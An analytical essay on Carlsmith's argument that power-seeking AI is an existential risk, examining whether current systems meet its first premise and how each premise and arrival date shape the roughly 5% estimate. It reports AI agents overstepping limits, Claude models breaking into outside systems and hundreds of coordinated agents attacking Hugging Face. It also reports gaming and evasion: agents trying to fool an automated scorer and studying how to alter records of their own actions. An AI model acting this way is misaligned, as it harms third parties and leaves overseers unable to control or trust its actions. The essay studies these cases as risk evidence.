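In 2021 Carlsmith thought that existing systems did not satisfy the premise. He came closest to revising that view in an early 2025 essay from his series *How do we solve the alignment problem?*, which lists what an AI system would need before it might "go rogue", meaning seek power in ways nobody intended. He wrote that existing AI agents "already satisfy many of these prerequisites". He specified in a footnote that current agents can plan, that their plans drive what they do, that they stick to a plan well enough to carry it out, and that they aim at outcomes in the world, all "at least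 in weak forms". He found it harder to say whether the plans they consider include rogue ones, or whether they aim at outcomes far enough ahead for seizing power to be useful.

This doesn't settle whether current systems are APS systems, because the list omits advanced capability and includes a time horizon that the APS definition doesn't require. In a March 2026 essay on restraining AI development, Carlsmith discussed what a wiser civilisation would do "as we start to approach transformatively powerful systems". That is a higher bar than the APS definition, so the phrase doesn't settle the question either. The answer depends on how current systems compare with each part of the definition.

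### Advanced capability

There is now good evidence that AI beats the best humans at tasks that might confer power. It is less clear whether AI can do nearly all of the work itself, as the definition requires.

AI has solved mathematical problems that people had tried and failed to solve. On 2 December 2026 Anthropic published a solution to the invariant subspace problem, credited to an internal Claude model. The problem asks whether every bounded linear operator (a well-behaved kind of transformation) on an infinite-dimensional Hilbert space must map some closed subspace into itself, other than the zero subspace and the whole space. The model constructed an operator for which no such subspace exists. An independent check, Go Check Yourself's *GCY's audit of Anthropic's claimed counterexample to the invariant subspace problem* (2026), rebuilt the computer-readable version of the proof and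 ran it through three separate proof checkers, all of which accepted it. Anthropic's researchers read the paper, confirmed it and improved its presentation.

Two weeks earlier Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, had announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, the most famous open question about prime numbers. According to *Anthropic Mathematician Claims He’s Solved the Riemann Hypothesis Using Claude* (Dupré, 2026), the proof fills more than 250,000 pages. Alpöge said he worked with Claude, so this was a collaboration. Humans also played a small part in Claude's earlier result on the Riemann zeta function, in August. Anthropic (2026) reports that the model's first responses were sceptical that it had found anything, and that it reached the result after "some encouraging prompts". That is very little help, but a person still had to see that the model should keep going.

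It is less obvious that pure mathematics confers power. Carlsmith counts scientific research among the abilities that do, but a counterexample in operator theory gives little power to whoever finds it. These results matter here mostly because the same kind of long, original reasoning would be valuable in engineering or codebreaking. Inferring that the ability carries over to those fields is fairly safe for general-purpose models.

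Carlsmith's list includes persuasion. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people and nearly 19,000 conversations. The experiments compared AI systems with laypeople, the winners of an online persuasion tournament, professional canvassers and world championship debaters. The experts could choose their issues, research them beforehand and practise for hours, and they could win £1,000 bonuses. The AI systems were still reliably more persuasive. In the last experiment, AI was more than three times as effective as canvassers from a British fundraising firm at persuading people to donate real money to Save the Children.

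The AI's advantage seems to have come from supplying more information faster. Experts who had trained with a coaching tool could tie with an AI limited to human response speed and message length. This doesn't count against the AI, since only its performance matters here. The AI also held the conversations itself, so full automation is not much in doubt. But the evidence is narrow, because a text conversation is a small part of what a campaign manager or a diplomat does, and someone still has to decide whom to persuade of what.

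The evidence on hacking comes from accidents. In September 2026 Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during security tests. The models were told they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left them connected. In a much larger incident in July, agents that OpenAI was testing on a hacking benchmark broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI had meant to keep the agents apart, but they found a way to communicate. The main outside account, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), reports that about 1,200 agents used a shared message board and about 700 joined the attack.

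These incidents show that AI agents can break into real systems with no human directing them, but not that they do it better than the best human hackers, because nobody gave human experts the same targets for comparison. The evidence from mathematics, by contrast, supports the claim of superiority better than the claim of autonomy.

The strongest evidence against advanced capability comes from the companies' own work. Google DeepMind reported in October 2026 that about 88% of its code changes still needed a human to steer or contribute. An APS system may wait for someone to give it a task, so the AI could still have automated the engineering if the humans only said what they wanted built, but not if they corrected it halfway through or wrote the difficult parts. The figure covers both kinds of involvement, but it would be surprising if nearly nine in ten changes needed a human only to assign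 the work.

Research is not fully automated either. *Anthropic Risk Report*, by the blogger thezvi, discusses a test of how well Anthropic's models can substitute for its researchers. Mythos 5 scored 50.3%, an earlier preview of Mythos scored 54.8%, and an unreleased model scored 62.8%. These scores are well below full substitution, though they don't measure the share of a researcher's job that a model can do. The most capable systems also appear to be ones the public can't use, which matters because the premise is about what people are able to build.

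### Agentic planning

Current agents easily meet Carlsmith's loose standard for planning, since in ordinary use they work through long tasks with little supervision. Claude, for example, formalised the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, rewriting it so that a computer can check every step. Udinmwen (2026), in *A famous 129-page proof became 13 million lines of code*, reports that this took 11 days with limited human guidance, though people had expected it to take years.

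How long an agent can work alone can be measured by how long it keeps going or by how long a skilled person would need for the same task, and the two measures give very different numbers. In the four incidents that Anthropic assessed, a single copy of Claude worked actively for between about 10 and 34 hours in each run. METR uses the second measure and puts a preview of Mythos at about three hours. That figure is much lower partly because it requires the model to succeed four times out of five. An agent that works for 34 hours may be making slow progress, or none. The definition sets no minimum duration, so neither measure shows whether the agent is planning.

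The Hugging Face incident is better evidence, because the agents had to work out for themselves what to do. OpenAI had unintentionally given many of them impossible tasks. They looked for a way to make the automated scorer pass them anyway, and Wijk and colleagues conclude that they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked. One agent reasoned that it should delegate rather than try to do everything, and became a coordinator. While active, it sent about a tenth of all the assignments on the message board, and nine of 30 randomly chosen agents had received work traceable to it. Some agents ran experiments likely to ruin their own chances on the test, because the results would help the others.

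Coordination sometimes broke down into conflicts, but the group reached milestones that the investigators thought even a long-running agent of similar ability probably couldn't have reached alone. Carlsmith lets several systems qualify together, so the group can fairly be judged as well as its members.

A sceptic could repeat Carlsmith's point about GPT-3, that a language model can write a plan without being guided by one. He still makes this distinction in his 2025 essay. Reading a model's written reasoning can't settle whether a plan is guiding it. Anthropic used a better method. It restarted a model from a point in an incident, with the evidence in front of the model altered, and checked whether the model then acted differently. If a system uses a model of the world to choose its actions, changing the relevant facts should change those actions.

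Claude Opus 4.7 had recognised that its target was a real company but had assumed that the company was part of the exercise. When the researchers added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, it went ahead significantly less often. Claude Mythos 5 repeatedly stated in its reasoning that it was in a simulation, but making it clearer that the surroundings were real didn't change its behaviour much, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.

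This is a reason to distrust what Mythos 5 wrote about its beliefs, but it doesn't show that the model wasn't planning. At several points, its reasoning included statements that the next step would work whether the environment was real or simulated. A planner concerned only with finishing its task would ignore whether the environment was real. Anthropic called the behaviour reckless, but a system that weighs outcomes badly can still be pursuing them.

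### Strategic awareness

Current language models can write sensible answers to Carlsmith's two test questions, about computing power and shutdown. It is much harder to establish whether the models use that knowledge when they plan.

The Hugging Face agents looked for access they didn't have, recruited other agents to help, gained administrator rights over a tool they shared, and studied how to alter the records of their own actions. In the most serious of Anthropic's incidents, Mythos 5 looked for money it could use to get past an obstacle. In each case a system sought some kind of power as a means to something else, which is the pattern that concerns Carlsmith.

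However, this was a small kind of power, and the plans involved almost no thought about people. The Hugging Face agents put great effort into modelling the scorer, but wrongly believed that it would check how they had obtained their answers. Human investigators could also read the records that the agents were trying to alter, yet in every case that Wijk and colleagues saw, the agents' stated reason was to fool the scorer. Their behaviour is only weak evidence that they understood what power over people would bring, since they prepared carefully for an automated scorer and apparently not at all for the engineers who ran it.

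Anthropic similarly found no sign that its models had goals beyond the assigned task or tried to evade oversight, and found that they misread evidence about whether they were on the real internet, in ways that favoured carrying on with the task. A system that is wrong about whether its actions affect anyone has an inaccurate model of something quite basic. But people also reason in self-serving ways, and Carlsmith only requires a system's models of the world to be about as good as a human's.

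The absence of any larger bid for power also doesn't show that AI agents lack strategic awareness. An agent that completes its task and stops may understand what power would bring but have no use for it. In one of Carlsmith's examples, a system has ten minutes to finish a coding task. Hacking into more computing power might help in principle, but the system may not have time to do it. He also allows that a system could have the necessary strategic awareness and still never consider a rogue plan.

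Researchers could get better evidence by giving an agent the same task many times while varying how useful some extra power would be, how likely people were to notice, and how they would respond. If the agent's plans changed as a sensible person's would, that would show it was using a model of these factors. Anthropic's method of restarting transcripts would suit this. Its result for Opus 4.7 is a small step towards such a test, since the model responded to whether people had authorised what it was doing.

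It is hard to infer from such tests what a model would do outside them. When Anthropic recreated the Mythos 5 incident in a simulation, two newer models took harmful actions only after correctly stating that their environment was simulated. Asking a model directly isn't reliable either. Mythos 5 was more willing to admit that it might have caused harm when the researchers told it that no outside observer would see the answer. This may be a sign that the model represents who is watching and what they might do, but there are simpler explanations, such as a habit of writing more cautiously for some audiences.

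### A lenient and a strict reading

On a lenient reading, the "set of tasks" can be narrow, such as persuading people in text conversations or finding a proof once somebody has posed the problem. A system would have strategic awareness if it could predict the effects of gaining more power as well as a person could, and used those predictions when they were plainly useful. On this reading, the premise is already true. The evidence is weakest for strategic awareness, because it concerns access to computers and help from other agents much more than power over people. The evidence also comes from several different models. These are general-purpose systems, so one of them probably has all three properties, but no single test has covered all three together.

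On a strict reading, a system must almost fully automate a task as broad as Carlsmith's own examples, such as scientific research, engineering or military strategy. Its plans must also visibly take account of how people would respond. No system described here meets this standard. Researchers and engineers at the leading AI companies still do a substantial part of the work, and nobody has shown that a model plans around human reactions in more than a narrow range of situations.

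Carlsmith's requirement that a system automate the tasks "~fully" supports the strict reading, while his deliberately low bar supports the lenient one. He told readers who wanted a more precise definition to use their own. He said he wanted to pick out systems whose power-seeking would be worth taking seriously, in aggregate, as a route to disempowering humanity. A program that is very good at raising money for charity doesn't obviously belong in that group, but hundreds of agents that organise themselves to break into a company are a better candidate. The strict reading seems closer to what he meant by advanced capability, and the lenient one closer to what he meant by planning, so the premise is nearly but not clearly satisfied, with 44 years left until its deadline.

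Someone who prefers the lenient reading can set the first premise at or near 100%, but this only shows that people can build APS systems. The credences for the later premises would then have to apply to systems like the ones described here, which may be too weak to make those premises likely. The Hugging Face attack slowed within days, partly because the agents hadn't found what they were looking for and partly because many of their runs had ended. Agents that could disempower humanity would have to be much harder to stop.

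In a simulated exercise based on its incidents, Anthropic found that Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for two newer models. The lower rate is encouraging about systems of roughly this strength. It is much weaker evidence about a system that could replace a whole research laboratory, which is the kind of system for which the alignment difficulty premise matters most.

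## How much the premise contributes to the 5%

Someone who thinks APS systems already exist can replace Carlsmith's 65% for the timelines premise with 100%. On his 2021 credences, this raises the total from 5.1% to 7.9%, a modest change for the premise that determines whether anyone can build the dangerous systems at all. Yet it is also the premise most likely to fail first. These results differ because they measure "contribution" in different ways, and the table gives four such measures. The figures are calculated from Carlsmith's published credences and are not his own estimates.

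| Premise | Credence | Total if this premise were certain | Change in total per ten points of credence | Share of the reduction from 100% to 5.1% | Chance that the argument first fails here |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Timelines | 65% | 7.9% | 0.8 points | 14.5% | 35.0% |
| Incentives | 80% | 6.4% | 0.6 points | 7.5% | 13.0% |
| Alignment difficulty | 40% | 12.8% | 1.3 points | 30.9% | 31.2% |
| High-impact failures | 65% | 7.9% | 0.8 points | 14.5% | 7.3% |
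| Disempowerment | 40% | 12.8% | 1.3 points | 30.9% | 8.1% |
| Catastrophe | 95% | 5.4% | 0.5 points | 1.7% | 0.3% |

### Certainty and smaller changes

Making a premise certain removes its credence from the multiplication. Without the timelines premise, the product is 80% × 40% × 65% × 40% × 95%, or 7.9%. This is Carlsmith's estimate of the risk if people can build APS systems by 2070. Certainty about either alignment difficulty or disempowerment instead would raise the total much further, to 12.8%. Carlsmith gave each of those premises 40%, so certainty about one of them multiplies the total by 2.5, compared with about 1.5 for the timelines premise, which he gave 65%.

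If any one of the six premises is false, catastrophe can't happen by this particular route, and the total falls to zero. Carlsmith wrote in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* that he would be "a *lot* less worried", at least for the next half-century, if he learned that one or more of the premises were false.

Most people who revise their timelines stop short of certainty, so the effect of a smaller change is often more useful. Changing the probability of the timelines premise by ten percentage points moves the total by 0.8 points. A reader with a different forecast can multiply it by 7.9% to get a new total. A credence of 30% gives 2.4%, and one of 90% gives 7.1%. Carlsmith thought a forecaster who went below roughly 10% would be "weirdly confident", and even 10% gives a risk of 0.8%.

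Raising timelines from 65% to 95% would add about 2.4 percentage points to the total, as would raising alignment difficulty from 40% to about 58%. The amount that research on a premise could change the total therefore depends on both the effect of each point and how far evidence is likely to move the credence.

These calculations change one credence and hold the other five fixed, but news that APS systems had arrived early might also change those.

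### Why the total is low, and where the argument first fails

If the reduction from 100% to 5.1% is divided among the premises by subtraction, each premise's share depends on the order in which they are taken. Suppose an argument has two premises, each with a credence of 50%. Each premise halves the probability, so they should get equal shares of the reduction from 100% to 25%. But subtraction assigns 50 percentage points to whichever premise comes first and only 25 to the other.

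Logarithms avoid this problem because they turn multiplication into addition. A premise's share is the logarithm of its credence divided by the logarithm of the total. For timelines, that is log(0.65) / log(0.0514), or 14.5%. Alignment difficulty and disempowerment each have a share more than twice as large. Timelines are therefore a fairly small part of why Carlsmith's total is as low as 5%.

The last column of the table shows how the world would most likely avoid this kind of catastrophe by 2070. If 1,000 futures matched Carlsmith's credences, nobody would become able to build APS systems in time in 350 of them. In another 130, people could build them but would lack strong incentives to. The alignment difficulty premise would fail in 312 of the remaining 520. The premises on high-impact failures, disempowerment and catastrophe would then fail in 73, 81 and 3 more, respectively, leaving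 about 51 futures that end in catastrophe.

Carlsmith's appendix provides the figures for this calculation. It rewords the premises as reasons for hope and gives the chance that each original premise fails if the ones before it hold: 35%, 20%, 60%, 35%, 60% and 5%. He wanted to see whether the new wording would change his answer, but he kept the credences consistent and got a matching 95% chance of avoiding catastrophe.

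The timelines premise rules out the most futures largely because it is applied first. The disempowerment premise has a 60% chance of failing when it applies, against 35% for timelines, but it applies only to the 135 futures in which all the earlier premises hold. If the premises were independent and disempowerment came first, it would rule out 600 futures, and timelines could rule out at most 140. Putting timelines first still makes sense, because it is hard to ask whether power-seeking by APS systems would disempower humanity in a future where nobody can build such systems.

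If the timelines premise is false, the safety may also be only temporary. The 350 include futures in which APS systems first become feasible in 2075, which could be just as dangerous as futures in which they arrived in 2065. A future in which people could build APS systems and found it fairly easy to make them safe is more reassuring, but the table counts both kinds as futures without a catastrophe by 2070.

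Carlsmith's three-premise version of the argument gives similar results. In that version, the timelines premise accounts for 13.9% of the reduction, and treating it as certain would raise the total from 4.6% to 7%.

Each later premise's share of the reduction is less stable, because it depends on how Carlsmith divides up what happens after APS systems become feasible. In the short version, the final premise alone accounts for 52% of the reduction. It is therefore safer to compare the timelines premise with all the later premises combined, which account for about 85% of the reduction in the six-premise estimate.

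### Carlsmith's sensitivity tests

Carlsmith changed several credences at once in the sensitivity tests that took his total as high as 40%. The timelines premise can't explain most of that increase, since raising it alone to 100% brings the total to only 7.9%. Even then, the five later credences would have to average about 83% to produce a total of 40%.

The same reasoning applies to the drift in his central estimate between about 1% and 10%. Lowering his credence in the timelines premise to 13% would bring the total down to 1%, but even certainty about timelines would not raise it to 10% unless he also became more pessimistic about a later premise.

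Carlsmith also tried a rough simulation, drawing each credence at random between a low and a high value. This produced a somewhat narrower spread of totals, because separate random draws are seldom all high or all low together. He warned that the simulation missed some of the correlations between premises, and suggested that variation towards higher risk might be especially worrying.

### "Dissolving" AI risk

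Alex Bates, who has a background in health economics, took this kind of simulation much further in the 2022 essay *'Dissolving' AI Risk*. Bates argued that people who multiply their best guesses overlook how uneven the resulting uncertainty is. The method came from Anders Sandberg, Eric Drexler and Toby Ord's study of the Fermi paradox, the puzzle of why nobody has detected alien civilisations.

Bates surveyed 42 people from online communities that discuss AI risk, 14 of whom described themselves as at least marginally expert. The questions followed Carlsmith's premises, but Bates replaced the timelines premise with an assumption that AGI had been invented and removed the 2070 deadline. Bates also added a premise that nobody would deliberately give the AGI a catastrophic task, to separate loss of control from misuse.

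| Premise in Bates's survey | All respondents | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Strong incentives to build and use AGI | 97.2% | 95.1% |
| Aligned systems much harder to build at first | 72.8% | 75.6% |
| Nobody deliberately gives AGI a catastrophic task | 62.5% | 69.3% |
| AGI meets inputs that let it do great damage | 85.1% | 85.9% |
| AGI goes on to disempower humanity | 57.0% | 75.9% |
| This is an existential catastrophe | 87.2% | 91.1% |
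| Product of the six | 18.7% | 29.6% |
| Risk when asked directly | 23.2% | 39.1% |

Bates then ran 5,000 simulations. Each one picked a random respondent's answer to each question separately and multiplied the six answers. About half of the results were below 3%, and about 5% were 50% or higher.

The results cluster at the low end because high answers can't offset one very low answer. Four answers of 60% and one of 10% multiply to about 1.3%, and a sixth answer of 100% leaves the product unchanged. Bates summarised the 5,000 results as a risk of 1.6% and concluded that we probably live in a world where the risk is below 3%.

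Bates also compared the answers from "safe" simulations (risk below 3%) and "dangerous" ones (risk above 35%). Answers about incentives were nearly the same in both groups. Low estimates of alignment difficulty were common in the safe group and almost absent from the dangerous one. Bates thought the most informative questions were whether someone would deliberately misuse the AGI and whether an AGI out of human control could go on to disempower humanity. The comparison can't be used to rank timelines against these questions, because the survey assumed that AGI would arrive.

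When comparing the experts with the whole sample, Bates also attributed almost all of the gap between 18.7% and 29.6% to the disempowerment premise. But based on the published averages, disempowerment accounts for only about 62% of the gap on a logarithmic scale, and most of the rest comes from the questions about deliberate misuse, catastrophe and alignment.

One of readers' two main objections to the 1.6% figure was about the kind of average. Bates used the geometric mean of odds, which is calculated by converting each of n probabilities to odds, multiplying the odds together, taking the nth root and converting the result back to a probability. This method gives very small probabilities a lot of influence. One commenter described a bet that is equally likely to have a 1% or a 49% chance of winning. The overall chance of winning is 25%, but the geometric mean of odds gives about 9%, so anyone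 who used it would turn down good bets.

The arithmetic mean of Bates's simulated results was about 9.7%. Another commenter pointed out that multiplying the mean answers to each question gives practically the same result without a simulation. Bates considered the choice of average debatable and said the spread mattered more, because a funder should prepare differently for a low-risk world and a high-risk one.

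The other objection was that mixing answers from different people treats their views on each premise as unrelated. A commenter imagined Aida, who gives each of six premises 10%, and Bjorn, who gives each 99%. Multiplying the six probabilities gives one in a million for Aida and about 94% for Bjorn, an average of 47%. If a simulation picks each answer at random from one of the two, the average falls to 2.6%. People who are optimistic about one premise are often optimistic about the next, and mixing their answers removes the consistently pessimistic forecasts that raise the average.

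When Bates checked the effect of mixing respondents' answers against the survey, the average risk was 17.3% with each respondent's answers kept together and about 9.7% with them mixed. Bates accepted that mixing might have lowered the result by about half, but thought this tolerable given how uncertain the whole subject is. Most of the difference between 18.7% and 1.6% therefore comes from the method of combining answers and the type of average, and the 1.6% is not a corrected version of Carlsmith's 5%.

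The spread of answers also probably doesn't describe different worlds we might live in. Two people can both say 50%, one because they think alignment is equally likely to be easy or nearly impossible, and the other because they think success depends on luck that nobody can predict. More research could help the first person but not the second, yet the survey would record the same answer from both. The warning about very low credences is still sound, because a reader who gives one premise 1% limits the total to at most 1%, whatever they think about the other five.

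The essay later won a $25,000 third prize in Open Philanthropy's 2023 contest for work that might change its views on AI. Schukraft (2023) cautioned in *Announcing the Winners of the 2023 Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest* that the judges didn't endorse every argument or conclusion in the winning essays.

*A Model-based Approach to AI Existential Risk*, a later paper that builds a model on Carlsmith's premises, puts the median total implied by the reviewers of his report at 9.15%, compared with his 5%. It also fits a distribution to the reviewers' differing answers, in which about a tenth of experts would put the risk above 17%. The paper treats this distribution as the spread of expert opinion, separate from uncertainty about what will happen.

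### Estimates that assume the systems arrive

Several forecasters have estimated the risk on the assumption that advanced AI arrives, which makes their figures roughly comparable to Carlsmith's 7.9%.

| Estimate | What it assumes | Deadline for the catastrophe | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carlsmith's 2021 credences | APS systems are feasible by 2070 | 2070 | 7.9% |
| Nick Beckstead, for the Future Fund | AGI is developed by 2070 | None | 15% |
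| Bates's survey | AGI is invented at some point | None | 18.7% multiplied, 23.2% asked directly |
| Samotsvety | AGI is developed by 2070 | None | 38%, from any AI-related cause |

In 2022 the Future Fund, a grantmaker backed by the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, offered prizes of up to $1.5 million for analysis that changed its views on AI. Those views were the personal credences of Beckstead, who worked there. He found Carlsmith's estimates for the premises "pretty reasonable", though he thought the total was perhaps somewhat low. One prize was $500,000 for analysis that lowered his credence from 15% to 7%. Adopting Carlsmith's 7.9% would have left him 0.9 percentage points above that threshold.

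Beckstead and Carlsmith disagreed less than the gap between 15% and 7.9% suggests. Beckstead's estimate assumed that someone had developed AGI that would transform the world about as much as cheap AI able to replace all human labour. Systems that powerful are more dangerous than ones that barely qualify as APS. His estimate also included catastrophes after 2070.

Beckstead had later timelines as well. He gave AGI a 20% chance by 2043 and 60% by 2100, and described his probability per year as falling gradually over the century. That implies about 40% by 2070. Multiplying by 15% gives a total of about 6%, close to Carlsmith's 5.1%. But the two divided the risk quite differently between timelines and what comes after, partly because they used different thresholds for the first step.

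FTX soon went bankrupt, and Beckstead wrote that the prizes would probably never be paid. Bates's essay placed in the smaller successor contest, which Open Philanthropy ran. Entrants were again asked about the date of AGI and the risk given AGI as separate questions, so they could change one answer without changing the other.

Samotsvety, a forecasting group co-founded by Lifland, answered the Future Fund's questions in 2022. Its 38% estimate is broader than Carlsmith's subject because it covers any existential catastrophe from AI, including misuse. The group also gave a 25% chance of a misaligned AI takeover by 2100, in answer to a question that used Carlsmith's definition of APS systems. The question assumed that no other catastrophe would come before such systems, but it didn't assume that they would arrive. If a takeover requires APS systems, the group's risk given their arrival by 2100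 must be at least 25%.

Most of the eleven forecasters had read or skimmed Carlsmith's report. Six were highly engaged in effective altruism, a movement in which concern about AI is common, before they joined Samotsvety. The other five gave lower risk estimates than the whole group, 23% compared with 38% and 14% compared with 25%. They were slightly more confident than the whole group that AGI would arrive by 2100, at 77% compared with 73%, so later timelines don't explain their lower estimates.

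The individual forecasters also disagreed less about when AGI would arrive than about whether it would cause an existential catastrophe. Their forecasts for AGI by 2100 ranged from 45% to 80%, less than a twofold difference. Their forecasts for the next twenty years varied more, from 10% to 70%. Their estimates of existential catastrophe given AGI by 2070 ranged from 4% to 98%, more than a twentyfold difference.

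## Why the date of arrival also affects the later premises

The timelines premise is true whether APS systems become feasible in 2027 or in 2068, but the two dates could bring quite different risks. The 7.9% implied by Carlsmith's other five credences is an average over all arrival dates up to 2070, weighted by how likely he thought each one. If early arrival is more dangerous than late arrival, someone who learns that the systems are arriving early should raise the 7.9% as well as replace the 65% with 100%, because the average includes later, safer arrivals that are now ruled out.

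### What more time would change

The date of arrival most obviously affects how much time there is for alignment research. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, Carlsmith expected full PS-alignment to be very difficult with methods like those of 2021, in which developers select systems for good measurable behaviour without directly controlling or understanding their objectives. But he added that 50 years is a long time to make progress, and someone who expects APS systems before 2030 can't count on most of those years.

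Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI safety organisation, gave his objections in *Comments on Carlsmith's "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* (Soares, 2021), which includes Carlsmith's replies. When Carlsmith asked how Soares's estimate would change if AGI came only after 2070, Soares said he would give humanity much better odds.

The two also disagreed about how much useful work could happen after the systems arrive. Carlsmith expected researchers to spend years studying systems advanced enough to teach them about the real problem, and he expected long delays before people relied on such systems widely. Soares expected a short and chaotic final stage. He thought how well prepared people were when that stage began mattered more than whether it lasted three months or three years. On his view, almost all the preparation has to happen before the systems arrive,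 so an early date does more harm.

An early date also makes present evidence more relevant, since the first APS systems would probably resemble today's AI. This could raise or lower the estimate of risk. The Hugging Face attack is more worrying if APS systems arrive in 2028 than if they arrive in 2060 and work quite differently. An early arrival also makes it more reassuring that newer Claude models took severely harmful actions less often than Mythos 5 did.

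Institutions also need time to respond to "warning shots", Carlsmith's term for misaligned power-seeking by systems weak enough for people to stop. He would rather these came early, because research and policy would have little time to catch up if the first serious ones came shortly before highly capable systems. Still, he doubted that a long gap would be enough. Scientists first calculated the greenhouse effect in 1896 and began to reach a consensus on climate change in the 1980s, but the problem was still getting worse in 2021. He also expected more capable systems to misbehave less often where people could see it, which might make an unsolved problem look solved.

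The length of this gap depends on how fast AI improves once it becomes dangerous, so the gap can be long even if dangerous AI arrives early. For example, slow progress from 2027 would leave more time to react than very fast progress from 2060.

Later arrival could make some things worse. Forethought's *Are Short AI Timelines Really Higher-Leverage?* describes a future in which AI fully automates AI research by the end of 2035. By then, AI at least as good as today's would have had a decade to spread through the economy and society, and China or a different set of companies might have taken the lead. Governments would have had more practice with AI, but more of the world's factories, vehicles and weapons might run without people. Carlsmith thought a misaligned system could take control of automated infrastructure much more easily than infrastructure that needs human workers.

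### The 2070 cut-off

The argument requires every premise to come true by 2070. If APS systems first become feasible in 2068, that leaves about two years for someone to deploy them and for them to do a trillion dollars of damage and disempower nearly everyone. The high-impact failures and disempowerment premises should therefore get lower credences if the systems arrive late, even if they are just as dangerous.

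To see how large this effect could be, suppose that arrival dates are spread evenly over the 49 years from 2021 to 2070, and that any disempowerment comes exactly ten years after the systems become feasible. About a fifth of the arrivals would then be too late for disempowerment to happen by 2070. If the average risk across all arrival dates is 7.9%, it must be about 9.9% for systems that arrive early enough. Learning that APS systems had arrived in 2026 would therefore raise the estimate by two percentage points for this reason alone.

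That rise doesn't reflect any difference in how dangerous the systems are, since a catastrophe in 2075 would be just as bad as one in 2065. Carlsmith didn't say how much a later deadline would increase his numbers, and he didn't mention a shortage of time among his reasons for doubting either premise. The cut-off may have had little influence on the credences he chose.

An early start also increases the danger before 2070. Carlsmith expected more and more actors to become able to build APS systems once the first could, unless people tried to prevent it. The longer this goes on, the more likely one of them will be careless.

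### Forecasts of risk by arrival date

Lifland (2022) wrote in *Forecasting thread* that earlier surveys had covered AI risk and timelines, but that he knew of none covering how the risk varies with the date AGI arrives. He invited readers of two online forums, LessWrong and the Effective Altruism Forum, to estimate the chance of an existential catastrophe caused by AI for each of five periods in which AGI might arrive. He also posted his own answer, which he described as exploratory.

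| When AGI arrives | Chance of arrival then | Risk if it does | Contribution to total risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before 2025 | 1% | 65% | 0.65 points |
| 2025 to 2030 | 8% | 60% | 4.8 points |
| 2030 to 2040 | 28% | 55% | 15.4 points |
| 2040 to 2060 | 25% | 50% | 12.5 points |
| After 2060 | 38% | 45% | 17.1 points |
| All dates | 100% | | 50.45 points |

Lifland reached these numbers by dividing the futures that go well into three groups. In 10% of all futures, alignment is fairly easy, and the date hardly matters. In another 20%, researchers solve it through hard technical work, and extra years probably help, although a later arrival might leave them less time to study powerful systems. In the last 20%, governments and companies also slow AI down. He wasn't sure a later date would help in that group, because the leading developers might care less about alignment by then, but he guessed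 it would be slightly better overall because there would be more warning shots.

To compare this with Carlsmith's method, suppose the deadline for AGI is 2060. Lifland's estimate of the total risk from AGI that arrives by then is about 33%. It would rise to about 54% if he learned only that AGI would arrive by 2060, and to 60% if he learned that it would arrive between 2025 and 2030. Most of the increase to 60% therefore comes from knowing that AGI will arrive by the deadline, and only about six points come from knowing that it will arrive early.

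Raising Carlsmith's 7.9% in proportion to the increase from 54% to 60% gives about 8.8%. This adjustment may be too small, because someone who already puts the risk above 50% has less room to raise it. Applying the change to the odds instead gives about 10%. The effect of the cut-off would be added to either figure, since Lifland's question set no deadline for the catastrophe.

Other participants gave very different answers. Some skipped a period.

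| Participant | Before 2025 | 2025 to 2030 | 2030 to 2040 | 2040 to 2060 | After 2060 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Daniel Kokotajlo | 95% | 90% | 75% | 50% | 50% |
| Hjalmar Wijk | 92% | 88% | 70% | 45% | 25% |
| Ryan Greenblatt | 73% | 53% | 41% | 30% | 28% |
| Katja Grace | | 12% | 11% | 8% | 4% |
| Joel Becker | | 10% | 10% | 9% | 9% |
| Matthew van der Merwe | 28% | 36% | | | 63% |

Most people thought earlier arrival was more dangerous, often by a wider margin than Lifland did. Combining Greenblatt's risk estimates with Lifland's probabilities of arrival would raise Carlsmith's 7.9% to about 11%. Grace's risk estimate is two-thirds lower for arrival after 2060 than for arrival in the late 2020s, although she was far more optimistic than Lifland at every date. Becker expected the date to have almost no effect, and van der Merwe thought late arrival was much more dangerous.

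The poll is weak evidence about the size of the effect. The participants were forum users who chose to answer, at least one voted twice by accident, and a reader had to ask which definition of AGI Lifland meant. But the poll does show that people who agree that the date matters can still disagree widely about the risk at any particular date.

One participant, who expected AGI unusually soon, explained why the risk might stay high even if AGI arrives late. AGI could arrive in 2042 because it was always going to take that long, or because a frightening accident in 2025 led to a ban that held for 15 years until North Korea built AGI anyway. In the second case, AI would be cheaper to make by then and might improve faster. The risk in futures where AGI happens to come late is therefore a poor guide to how much safer people would be if they deliberately delayed it.

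Early arrival could also change the later credences by showing whose judgement to trust. Carlsmith told Soares that the difficulty of alignment seems largely unrelated, in itself, to when the systems arrive. He thought a more likely link was that people such as Yudkowsky might be right about AI in general. If their timelines proved accurate, their pessimism about alignment would deserve more weight.

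Suppose a forecaster is 90% confident in an outlook where APS systems have a 10% chance of arriving by 2030 and a 5% risk of causing catastrophe once they do arrive. She puts the other 10% on an outlook where the chance of arrival by 2030 is 50% and the risk is 80%. In both, the systems arrive by 2070, so before learning the date she puts the risk at 12.5%. If the systems arrive by 2030, her confidence in the second outlook should rise to about 36%, and her estimate of the risk to about 32%. This is a much larger change than Lifland's, but it depends on there being only two outlooks. If she also considered an outlook where early arrival was likely and the risk was low, early arrival would raise her confidence in that one too.

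### The multiple-stage fallacy

People who multiply credences can easily leave out updates like this one. Yudkowsky made this point in 2016 as part of a general criticism of what he called the multiple-stage fallacy. His example was the statistician Nate Silver, who in August 2015 listed six stages Donald Trump would have to pass to win the Republican presidential nomination. Silver gave each a 50% chance, which made Trump's overall chance about 2%. Once Trump had passed four stages, Silver's estimates implied a 25% chance of passing the last two, but prediction markets gave him 74%. Since Trump had got that far, he was evidently a stronger candidate than Silver had assumed.

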